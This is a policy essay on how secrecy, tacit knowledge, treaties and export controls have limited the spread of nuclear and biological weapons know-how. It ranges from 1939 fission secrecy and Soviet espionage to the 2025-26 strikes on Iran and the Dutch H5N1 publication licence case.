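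Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team expected others to publish first, which would make it hard to get money for their work on nuclear power. The request seemed to come from two refugees on the margins of an American laboratory, since neither Fermi nor Bohr had written in support. The French had also read a press release that wrongly implied an American group had already announced their result, and they thought a bomb was many years away. Their paper of 22 April 1939 reported between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments.

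The unilateralist's curse described by Bostrom and colleagues fits this case fairly well, since a single well-meaning group undid the restraint of the rest. But the French also doubted that everyone else would keep quiet, in addition to misjudging the danger. A treaty with some way to check compliance would have addressed that doubt better than a telegram did.

A second attempt to withhold results, in 1940, succeeded. Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it was suitable for a reactor, and the head of the group's laboratory asked Fermi to keep the result secret. German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published a closely related result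 without seeing its significance. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee to screen papers on fission for the American journals. Within weeks, the committee had stopped all sensitive publication in the field without government help.

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more cautious. According to *New report* (2015), MIRI's summary of her study, Szilard's patent neither kept the chain reaction secret nor brought it to the military's attention, but his other efforts kept many sensitive results out of print. Those efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may have mattered little, because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons.

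The conditions of 1940 were also unusually favourable to secrecy. The physicists had to win over journal editors in only one country, France was falling to the German army, and the facts they were hiding were particular measurements that a rival could get wrong. The 1939 attempt, which resembled an international agreement, failed even though it required only a delay in publication.

### What spies and official reports gave away

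Once the United States began the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb, the army took over the job of keeping secrets and kept Germany out. According to a history of the project by the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but most of the spies were soon caught and none got inside the project.

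Spies passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Ord cites a Soviet estimate of 10,000 typewritten pages of stolen material. The physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied detailed documents on the plutonium bomb, and a British official passed on a summary of Britain's bomb research in September 1941, around the time American scientists received it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Since the first Soviet test came in 1949, four years after the American one, perfect security might have extended the American monopoly to five or six years.

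Ord guesses that spying will remain very effective. He argues that even a group with security as tight as the Manhattan Project's would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years of each breakthrough. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, counts Ord among the sceptics about secrecy and says Grace judged Szilard's success to be limited or ambiguous. Ord himself raises the strongest objection to his guess, which is that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and it drew on an existing spy network and on communist sympathisers in Western universities, who often acted from conviction and were insulted by offers of money.

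Secrecy itself also revealed information. Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of well-known physicists had vanished from the journals. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project meant to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. The first version included a sentence, which the government had meant to leave out, about a problem in running reactors. The second version omitted it, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line learned that the problem was important. Any regime that withdraws or edits information risks drawing attention to it in this way, which is a form of the attention hazard that Bostrom described.

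Published results could still go unnoticed. The countries that would have gained most overlooked several key results that appeared in prominent journals during the war. Soviet scientists found the Berkeley paper three years after it was published, when their spies had already told them about plutonium.

The biggest secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Before 1945, a government risked spending a fortune on a weapon that did not work or came too late for the war. Hiroshima showed every government that a bomb could work, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once. Protecting blueprints could not have kept this secret once the United States had used the weapon.

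### Designing a bomb from public sources

Outsiders soon tested how much protection the remaining secrets gave. In the autumn of 1945 William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn what they could about the bomb. According to Physics Today (2012), they started from the official report and worked outwards "into dangerous territory", then compiled their seminar notes into a book manuscript. They did this partly as a political protest against the secrecy surrounding nuclear physics.

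The laboratory at Livermore in California, one of America's two centres for nuclear weapons design, ran a more deliberate test between 1964 and 1967. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the next, or "nth", country to get the bomb. David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, who had recently finished doctorates in physics and knew nothing of weapons work, tried to design a bomb using only unclassified publications. When they needed an experimental result, they described the experiment on paper, and experienced designers told them what the result would have been. The laboratory judged that their design would work.

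The experiment is good evidence that secrecy no longer protected the basic design of a fission bomb, but it does little to show that three people could build one. The physicists did not have to obtain plutonium, shape it, make the other parts, or assemble and test a device. They also did not have to get government funding or hide a factory from foreign intelligence. The designers who answered their questions spared them failed experiments that would have used up a real newcomer's time and materials.

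The early years of the Livermore weapons laboratory suggest how much written knowledge leaves out. Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal of intelligence studies, describes how Livermore opened in 1952 with access to everything that Los Alamos, the original weapons laboratory, had written down. Its first two tests failed, and one did not destroy the tower that held the device. The comparison is not quite fair, because Livermore had chosen unfamiliar designs and materials, but its staff were well trained, worked in the same country as Los Alamos and had full access to the secrets.

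### Can the skill be lost?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded from the history of the weapons' spread and from designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to making them. In their view, if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, the skill would die with the people who had it, and nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. Copying old documents would not be enough to bring them back, so a country that wanted them again would have to go through something like the original invention, with its failures and delays.

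The scarcity of skilled designers gives the argument some support. Dennis reports that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 designers at that level. Countries that obtained plans still had to learn how to do the work. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's documents but took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, because it had to build a nuclear industry and rediscover American techniques. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and employed Fuchs, but it also had to work out much of the process again after Congress cut off cooperation in 1946. It first tested a bomb in 1952.

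Both countries succeeded, however, which shows the limit of the argument. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but is unlikely to stop it. Later builders have advantages that the Manhattan Project lacked. They know that the weapon works, and they can draw on skills from civilian metallurgy, electronics and nuclear power. A disarmed world would keep all of these advantages, so a state that broke the agreement would have to relearn how to build the weapon but would still have most of the related skills.

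Equipment also tends to replace tacit knowledge. Dennis cites the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. The same happened with particle accelerators, which at first nobody could build without someone trained at Berkeley. A treaty that relied on a technique being difficult would therefore weaken as manufacturers made the technique easier, even if nobody broke the rules.

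MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea has influenced thinking about disarmament more than thinking about secrecy. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex for good, along with the loss of its materials, institutions and political meaning. Such erosion is one of the few ways a ban could reduce the amount of dangerous knowledge in the world, but it is slow and requires every country to stop practising.

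### Material, and the know-how for making it

The Manhattan Project spent about 60 per cent of its budget on separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Ord writes that the simpler of its two bombs was easy to design by comparison. The United States and Britain also tried to control the raw material, and by the end of the war they held about 90 per cent of the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore. When the Soviet Union, then an ally, officially asked for purified uranium, the Americans deliberately sent impure uranium. This slowed the Soviet programme. According to its head, ore that Soviet forces found in defeated Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. But low-grade ore is too common for a monopoly to last.

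A shortage of one material caused a delay of a year, about as much time as historians think the Soviet Union saved through all its spying. For countries with smaller economies than the Soviet Union's, the cost of a separation plant was a far greater obstacle than the lack of any document.

But that obstacle depended on a gap in knowledge. During the war, the American, British and Soviet programmes all tried to separate uranium with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed, and gave up. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States built working centrifuges, which were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord, drawing on the work of the physicist R. Scott Kemp, notes that the decisive improvements were fairly minor and used existing engineering. The wartime teams had settled on a basic design too early.

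Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) is a history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries. It shows that small teams with modest resources repeatedly built working machines without foreign help. Kemp therefore argued that controls on technology cannot be the main barrier to proliferation and that a state's motives matter more. If he is right, inspectors can still count nuclear material, but a state no longer needs an enormous industrial effort or a foreign supplier to make it in secret.

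*Constraining potential bomb builders*, a letter to Physics Today, applies the same reasoning to a "knowledge nonproliferation treaty". It argues that such a treaty would not help, because people produce knowledge as well as transport it, and scientists in developing countries have access to the same foundations as the original discoverers. This objection is stronger against a permanent blockade than against a treaty meant only to buy time. Centrifuges fit for industry took a decade or more to develop after the first wartime failures.

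### The Khan network

The best-known trade in nuclear know-how combined documents, equipment and advice. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to URENCO, a European enrichment company, and brought knowledge of its centrifuges back to Pakistan. A network around him later supplied centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The NPT's ban on assistance did not bind the sellers directly, because they were not a government acting under the treaty and Pakistan had never joined it.

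Dennis doubts that the most alarming of these deals would have worked. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for making weapons, but Libya had previously bought advanced arms that nobody in its forces could operate, and it is unclear who there could have run the system. The country would have depended on its supplier for every skill. It gave up the programme at the end of 2003. According to press reports that Dennis treats with some caution, in 1982 China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Even this gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's work.

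Iran got much more out of what it bought, because it had engineers who could learn from it. It had plenty of information about centrifuges but lacked some of the practical details that experienced workers know. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* describes how technicians assembled centrifuges with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that were enough to unbalance and destroy the machines. The Iranians found the cause by trial and error, after losing a number of centrifuges and probably a few weeks.

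A rule against selling designs would therefore have mattered most for buyers like Iran, which could supply the missing skill themselves, and least for buyers like Libya. It would also have been easier to enforce against Khan than against an ordinary leak of documents, because his customers wanted parts as well as drawings, and parts have to be shipped.

### Forecasts, and the states that chose not to build

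American intelligence misjudged the spread of nuclear weapons twice, in opposite directions. In 1949 it thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come by mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one within months. Analysts then expected the bomb to spread almost everywhere. Robichaud's history in Asterisk quotes Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, who wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted building a bomb once it was physically able to. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. He had recently read a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, naming eight states that might acquire weapons by 1973.

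| State named in the 1963 study | What it did |
|---|---|
| China | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Secretly built a bomb in 1967 |
| India | Exploded a device in 1974 |
| South Africa | Built six weapons, then dismantled them in 1989 |
| Australia, Germany, Japan, Sweden | Never built one |

Four of the eight eventually got the bomb, two of them by 1973. Pakistan and North Korea, which the study did not name, also got it. Those two and the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India and Israel are today's nine nuclear-armed countries.

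Kennedy's warning was more accurate about how many countries would be able to build nuclear weapons than about how many would build them. Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries keep some capacity to build a bomb as a hedge, which is close to the top of Kennedy's range. So the know-how and the industry spread roughly as officials feared, but the forecasters, like Healey, wrongly assumed that any government that could build the bomb would.

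According to Robichaud, the great majority of governments weighed the costs and benefits of nuclear weapons and decided not to acquire them. The United States offered its allies protection if they gave up their own nuclear plans, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' plans. After India's test in 1974, exporting countries agreed on lists of equipment that they would sell only under inspection. States that cheated risked sanctions, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. A norm against acquiring nuclear weapons developed alongside the taboo against using them.

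Technical barriers influenced these decisions. A government that would have spent two years and a little money on a bomb might refuse to spend fifteen years and a large part of its budget, with a risk of sanctions along the way. Secrecy and export controls made a bomb harder and more expensive to build, so they partly explain decisions that look purely political. But they could have this effect only because making a bomb was already expensive. If a dangerous method were cheap to use once someone knew it, far more governments, and perhaps individuals, would have to decide against it for other reasons.

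### What the treaty itself achieved

It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the NPT, because states that never wanted the bomb, or no longer wanted it, had the least to lose by signing. Simply comparing members with non-members therefore overstates the treaty's effect. Few members have tried to build weapons, while India, Israel and Pakistan all stayed out and built them. Robichaud points out that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also stayed out in the treaty's early years, when some of the states outside it had active weapons programmes. All three joined in the 1990s, after they had given up their nuclear ambitions.

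An invented example shows how misleading it can be to compare treaty members with non-members. Suppose that 20 states out of 100 are tempted by nuclear weapons and that each of these has a 30 per cent chance of starting a programme, while each of the other 80 has a 1 per cent chance. Suppose too that the treaty has no effect, and that 78 of the untempted states join but only 2 of the tempted ones. Members will then start programmes at a rate of about 1.7 per cent and non-members at a rate of about 27 per cent. The treaty would appear to have cut the risk by a factor of about 16, even though the difference comes entirely from which states joined.

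States may join the NPT for the same reasons that would have kept them from seeking weapons anyway. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in their statistical study *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They still found that states that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and concluded that it had played an important part in limiting proliferation.

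Their result is evidence against the view that states would have acted the same way without the NPT. It isn't conclusive, because any such method depends on how well researchers can measure a government's private wish for a bomb. It may also miss benefits to non-members, such as the reassurance a state felt when its neighbours joined. The more serious difficulty for a knowledge treaty is that the NPT combines a promise, inspections, trade in peaceful technology and the threat of punishment, so evidence that the whole package works does not show that its restrictions on know-how do. Such a package also may not be possible whenever it is needed. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

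### Iran since June 2025

The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme has tested whether force can destroy know-how. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. After the strikes the Arms Control Association, an American research group, said that force alone could not destroy Iran's extensive nuclear knowledge, the newspaper Dawn reported. Israel's ambassador to France argued that losing senior scientists would seriously damage Iran's ability to rebuild.

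The two countries went to war with Iran again in late February 2026 and targeted its nuclear knowledge more systematically than before. An Israeli security source told CNN that the targets included scientists, libraries, archives, laboratories and "the ranks that could replace them" (Salem and Shalev, 2026, *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe*). The strikes hit particular university departments and killed junior figures as well as leaders. In the same article, Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on Iran's nuclear programme at Sciences Po in Paris, said that Iran could still build a simple bomb within one to two years if the war stopped and its leaders chose to. US intelligence had found no evidence that Iran was trying to build one.

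In *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, an essay for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) argues that killing experts may slow the work for a while but leaves in place the scientific system that trained them and whatever they had already taught others. After the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law that required higher enrichment and threatened to reduce inspections. The killing may have removed some expertise, but it did not make the government want the programme less.

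Other analysts put more weight on what Iran has lost. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told Fox News that Iran would find successors to the dead scientists but struggle to replace their experience, and that fear might keep successors away from weapons work (*Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*). He and his colleagues had identified at least 11 sites linked to weapons research that had been attacked since 2024, but he said the full effect remained unclear. Shay Khatiri, in *Is It True That Iran’s Nuclear Knowledge Can’t Be Bombed Away?*, wants to extend the campaign and make the scientists choose between defection and death. He warns that Saudi Arabia and Egypt will probably start their own programmes if Iran keeps its enrichment plants.

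Later assessments mostly describe a delay. In July 2026 former senior security officials said that Iran still had highly enriched uranium, advanced centrifuges and the expertise to rebuild (Ynet, *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program*, 2026). The Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai similarly judged in November that the strikes had set the programme back significantly but that Iran kept the resources to restore it (Cohen, *The threat from Isfahan*, 2026). In December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told Vesti.ru that the students of the murdered professors were now carrying on their work (*Атомную промышленность Ирана не уничтожить военными ударами, заявили в ОАЭИ*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is also what we would expect from MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because tacit knowledge survives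 as long as someone has passed it on.

None of these estimates isolates the effect on expertise. Iran is believed to have kept much of its enriched uranium, including more than 200 kilograms at Isfahan, enough for roughly five weapons after further enrichment. Grajewski's estimate of one to two years assumes that Iran has both the uranium and the know-how. If Iran lost the uranium, the surviving scientists would have to repeat the slowest and most visible part of the work.

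The attacks may also spread the knowledge they were meant to destroy. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned, in remarks reported by Fox News, that Iranian scientists might sell their expertise abroad if the state became unstable. Agahi recalls that the United States dealt with the same danger after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 by funding civilian research by former weapons scientists, partly through an International Science and Technology Center founded in 1992, so that they would not need to sell what they knew. The effort did not reach everyone. Dennis cites a 2011 IAEA report suggesting that a former Soviet weapons scientist had taught Iranians to make specialised detonators. The effort also depended on governments letting foreigners fund their laboratories, which Iran's present government is unlikely to allow.

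## How do existing rules control technical information that crosses borders?

Governments restrict the spread of know-how through export licensing, the same system that covers machine tools and chemicals. An exporter needs its government's permission to send a listed item abroad, and the lists include the information needed to make or use the items. When that information travels by email, download, teaching or conversation, officials call this an intangible technology transfer. The rules cover much industrial know-how but exempt most science, and officials have few ways to detect unreported transfers.

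### The suppliers' groups and Resolution 1540

Four informal groups of exporting countries draw up the main control lists. Their wording on technology goes back to a Cold War committee through which Western states restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, according to *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In the 1970s the committee agreed to control the technology for everything on its lists, as far as each country's law allowed. In the early 1990s it narrowed this to technology "required" for a listed item, and the four groups adopted the same approach.

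| Group | What it tries to prevent | Unlisted items its members should also control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | The spread of nuclear weapons | Anything a buyer may want for a nuclear explosive, in any country |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | The spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction | Anything a buyer may want for such delivery systems, in any country |
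| Australia Group | The spread of chemical and biological weapons | Anything a buyer may want for such weapons, in any country |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Destabilising build-ups of conventional arms and dual-use goods | Dual-use items for military use in a country under an arms embargo |

The rules in the last column are called catch-all controls. They matter for knowledge because nobody can list every useful drawing in advance.

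The groups cannot make law. Their members agree on a list, and each government then writes it into national law and decides on licence applications itself. The Australia Group did not decide to cover intangible transfers until 2002 (Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*). It has 43 participants and the Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 (Himmel, 2019, *Emerging Dual-Use Technologies in the Life Sciences*), so most of the world has no say in the lists. Developing states have long complained about this.

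UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004 after the discovery of the Khan network, made export controls a duty for every state. States must "take and enforce effective measures" against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including controls on related technology. The resolution relies on existing treaties, arrangements and national lists to define that technology, so a government outside the suppliers' groups has to copy their lists or write its own. The Council has been more specific about North Korea, telling all states to prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans that could help the country's nuclear programme.

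### Technical data and technical assistance

The groups define technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. It can take the form of technical data or technical assistance. Technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, specifications and manuals, are explicit knowledge. Technical assistance means instruction, training, consulting and the passing on of working skills, and much of the knowledge it conveys is tacit.

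Controls on data alone would miss the help that recipients often need to use it. In the 1970s the Chinese company Xian Aero-Engine arranged to assemble a Rolls-Royce jet engine under licence, hoping to learn to make its own version. Rolls-Royce offered training as well as the design. According to Bromley and Maletta, the company still failed to master the technology, partly because it made few engines and partly because it would not tell the British what it was doing, so it could not use the help they offered.

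Teaching can also contribute to a weapons programme without anyone intending it. Rihab Taha, who led Iraq's development of biological weapons, had studied plant diseases for a doctorate at the University of East Anglia in England. Bromley and Maletta think she probably acquired much of the necessary knowledge there, but say it is unclear whether Iraq sent her for that purpose.

### How a licence works

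Suppose an engineer at a German company wants to email drawings of a fermenter, a vessel for growing microorganisms, to a customer in Brazil. Vaccine makers use fermenters, but a biological weapons programme could too, so the Australia Group lists some models and the European Union (EU) has copied the entry into its own list.

The company first has to check whether its fermenter matches the entry. If it does, the company must then check whether the drawings are "required" for it. The term covers only the information responsible for the features or performance that put the fermenter on the list, so a detailed drawing of such a feature would need a licence, but a photograph in a sales brochure would not. Drawings that are already public would not need one either.

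The company then has to establish that the email is an export. Under EU law it is, because it goes outside the EU, and it would be one even if the recipient worked in the company's own Brazilian office. An email to France would usually need no licence. For a few close partners, such as Japan and the United States, a general authorisation covers most listed items, so the company need not apply for each transfer. Brazil is not among them, so the company applies to the German licensing office, which considers who the customer is and how they will use the drawings. The office may ask for a signed statement of the end use. Himmel reports about 690 refusals across the EU in 2016, for goods and information combined.

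Even if the fermenter is not on the list, the company needs a licence when the customer may want it for a weapon. This catch-all rule depends on what the company knows about its customer, and Himmel notes that a seller can struggle to work out a foreign buyer's intentions.

Different rules apply if the engineer delivers the same information in another way. Reading the specifications over the telephone counts as an export, although Dutch guidance applies this only when the description is detailed enough for the listener to reproduce the technology. The EU regulation that Bromley and Maletta studied largely did not cover flying to Brazil to train the customer's staff, because it was part of trade policy and could not govern the movement of people. A separate EU measure covered such training only if it related to weapons of mass destruction or, at each government's discretion, to military uses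 in embargoed countries. In 2021 the EU replaced the regulation with one that includes an article on technical assistance, but that article also applies mainly to help with weapons and military uses.

### Deemed exports

The Brazilian customer might instead visit the German factory and look at the drawings there. No information crosses a border until the visitor goes home, and EU law did not treat such a visit as an export. American law does. Under its "deemed export" rule, anyone who releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. A professor in Ohio who shows a controlled design to a Chinese doctoral student therefore needs the same permission as if she had emailed it to China. (Foreigners with permanent residence do not count.)

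The United States applies the rule abroad as well. If a European company shows controlled American technology to an employee from a third country, it makes a "deemed re-export". European companies and institutes may therefore have to track the nationality of their staff and students to comply with American law. Bromley and Maletta found that suppliers often did not tell them which items the rule covered. The penalties can be severe. In 2009 an American court sentenced a retired university professor to four years in prison for arms export violations involving a Chinese citizen.

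Some European countries have similar rules. Germany counts supervising doctoral students as a possible form of technical assistance, and Hungary applies its controls to transfers to foreigners in Hungary. Others rely on visas, which can mean screening students by nationality.

### Why most science is exempt

All four suppliers' groups exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research". The public-domain exemption is a practical necessity, since no licence can keep a published method from foreigners. It also means that control ends once information is published, no matter who publishes it. An engineer who needs a licence to email a design to one customer would commit an offence by posting it on a public website without one, but the posting might, in principle, free everyone else from the rules on that design.

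The second exemption applies before publication, and Europe and America define it differently. The EU definition, taken from the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers research to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles, "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective" (quoted in Himmel). America exempts "fundamental research", which includes both basic and applied work in science and engineering, provided that scientists would ordinarily publish the results and share them widely. A university team developing a vaccine might therefore be exempt in America, because it means to publish, but not in Europe, because a vaccine is a practical aim.

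The American exemption reflects a policy that President Reagan adopted in 1985, after his administration had tried to restrict scientific communication in several fields. Federally funded fundamental research was to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify any work it needed to keep secret. The US National Academies' 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* explains that classification normally applies only to work done in government laboratories or under government contract. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which is "born classified" under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, even if a private researcher produces it without government involvement.

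In the 1980s the American government tried to put some academic papers on cryptography, the science of codes, under export control. It dropped the attempt in exchange for an informal arrangement in which many cryptographers send their papers to the National Security Agency before publication. The National Academies think this worked partly because the field was small. Its leading journal published about 20 papers a year, while the American Society for Microbiology's journals published 6,000.

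Officials who screened biology papers in the same way would be looking for very few of them. Himmel cites a survey of 74,000 biology papers in the Nature group's journals between 2004 and 2008, which found 28 on research of dual-use concern, or about one in 2,600. A licensing office would have to read a great deal of harmless work to find such papers, unless authors identified their own. The National Academies concluded that mandatory controls on information in the life sciences would be difficult and expensive, and would probably improve security little.

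### The H5N1 paper

The clearest case of nonproliferation law applied to a scientific article involved Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. He had American government funding to study whether H5N1, a bird flu virus, could evolve to spread between people. The virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but they had caught it from birds. In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) quotes him as saying that someone had persuaded him to do "something really, really stupid".

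His team sent its paper to the American journal Science, whose editors consulted the US National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work. The NIH then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended leaving out the details that others would need to repeat the experiment. It gave the same advice on a similar study that Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted to Nature. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board worried mainly about deliberate misuse, and at first gave less weight to accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

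Other experts disagreed and recommended full publication at a meeting organised by the World Health Organization in February 2012, because they thought the findings would help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the virus. The American board saw revised manuscripts in March and reversed its advice, although Enemark reports that a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper.

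Many Dutch officials also wanted to block publication, but no law allowed them to, so they turned to export control. The EU's export control list includes highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses and also covers the technology for listed items, so sending the revised manuscript to a journal in Washington was an export unless an exemption applied. Enemark describes this as the first time any European government had required an export licence for a scientific manuscript. By then, Fouchier had already presented his first results in Malta, and the journal and the American board had an earlier version of the paper.

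Fouchier first refused to apply for an export license to publish his H5N1 study. A ministry spokesman insisted that the exemption for basic research did not cover the work, and Fouchier replied, "We do not want to create a precedent here" (CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, and soon applied under protest.

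On 23 April 2012 the Dutch government brought together thirty experts on health, science, security and nonproliferation, along with the researchers. Both journals and several other governments, including those of Indonesia and Vietnam, sent representatives. According to a letter to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the meeting was meant to inform the government's decision, not to make recommendations. The state secretary granted the licence four days later. In an earlier letter, Bleker (2012), in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, told parliament that he had taken into account the American board's favourable advice and the American government's acceptance of it. Science published the paper in June. The Dutch licensing decision was a second check on the paper, but it relied partly on the American review.

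Erasmus sued to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. It argued that his work was basic research, because he wanted to understand how the virus could spread between mammals, and that his methods were already well known. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland rejected both arguments. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. It also ruled that the exemptions should be read strictly, and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

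The last point is sensible, since a rule hardly limits people who can exempt themselves from it. But the court defines a practical goal very broadly. Most experiments aim to make something happen, so few laboratory studies of listed pathogens would qualify for the exemption under this reading. Fouchier had also hurt his own case by advertising the study's practical value for surveillance, vaccines and drugs. Under the American definition, his purpose would have mattered less than his intention to publish, so the same paper would probably have been exempt.

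Scientists objected that the law was never meant for manuscripts. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, told CIDRAP News that export licences were for tangible, clearly listed things. Officials had generally applied the law that way, but its text had covered technical data for years. Fouchier's objection to the list itself is harder to answer. He said that researchers across the EU would now need licences for hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens. Yet the ruling, as he read it, would not affect his planned experiments on H7N9, an unlisted flu virus that had killed 43 people in China that year.

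On 15 July 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling without deciding whether the government had been right. It held that Erasmus had no case to bring, because it had applied for a licence and received one. The Dutch government considered itself vindicated. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity, told Arms Control Law that most people assumed the rules of 2011 still applied. He said a scientist who wanted to challenge them would have to go to court before asking for a licence. The scientist would then have to hold back the paper, possibly for years, or publish it and risk prosecution.

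Van der Bruggen also pointed out the oddity that a scientist who published in a Dutch journal would not formally be exporting anything, although readers abroad could have the article within minutes. Neither court addressed this. The rule also gave scientists little help earlier, when they were choosing experiments. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the code of conduct and had used the code when he planned the work. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission to advise scientists throughout a project, but in October 2014 the government decided that its existing offices had enough expertise. The academy responded that there was "the same uncertainty as before", Erasmus Magazine reported.

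Enemark's main criticism is that the government could only refuse the licence or allow full publication. He proposes a "permit for targeted export", which would let scientists send uncertain findings to recipients selected in advance, such as laboratories working on vaccines. This would have suited the H5N1 case better than either option. But someone would have to choose the recipients and trust them all to keep the findings secret. Restricted access can also slow the search for a treatment, as had already happened when the botulinum sequence was withheld.

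### Uneven practice and weak enforcement

Bromley and Maletta looked for other European cases like Fouchier's and found none on public record. They could not tell how many EU governments would require a licence for a sensitive paper. Some governments appeared to leave the matter to universities. In Flanders, for example, researchers report to an ethics committee or a dual-use contact point, which gives an opinion on whether the work should go ahead and be published.

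The same paper found that EU governments differed even on what counts as an export. In Germany, a company that moved a controlled file to a server outside the EU had exported it, even if nobody opened it. British officials looked at where the person opening the file was, and Dutch officials did the same, but only if the server was secure. Some governments held that a traveller who opened her own work email outside the EU had exported its contents, while others saw no breach unless she showed them to someone.

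Companies can respond to such differences by moving. Gamma sold intrusion software, which lets police and intelligence agencies break into computers and phones, and Germany reportedly required it to get a separate licence for each sale. Until 2016, Italy let Gamma's competitor Hacking Team sell to many countries under a single multi-year licence. Gamma later reportedly moved its intrusion software work to countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Bromley and Maletta caution that too little licensing data is public to show whether the stricter rules were the reason.

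The controls on intrusion software also show how hard it is to describe dangerous knowledge in a list. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on technology for intrusion software. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their tools for testing networks and their reports disclosing flaws. The American government delayed applying the controls and asked for changes, but the members did not add notes exempting the disclosure of flaws until 2017.

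Enforcement is a more basic weakness. Emails leave little physical trace and conversations leave even less, so governments depend on companies and universities to recognise controlled information and record where it goes. Inspectors can audit the records but may not be able to tell whether someone has falsified them. Bromley and Maletta report that Dutch customs authorities could demand strong protection for data on remote servers but were concerned that it was unclear how they would check it. Universities were sometimes slow to cooperate, and many scientists did not know that the rules applied to them.

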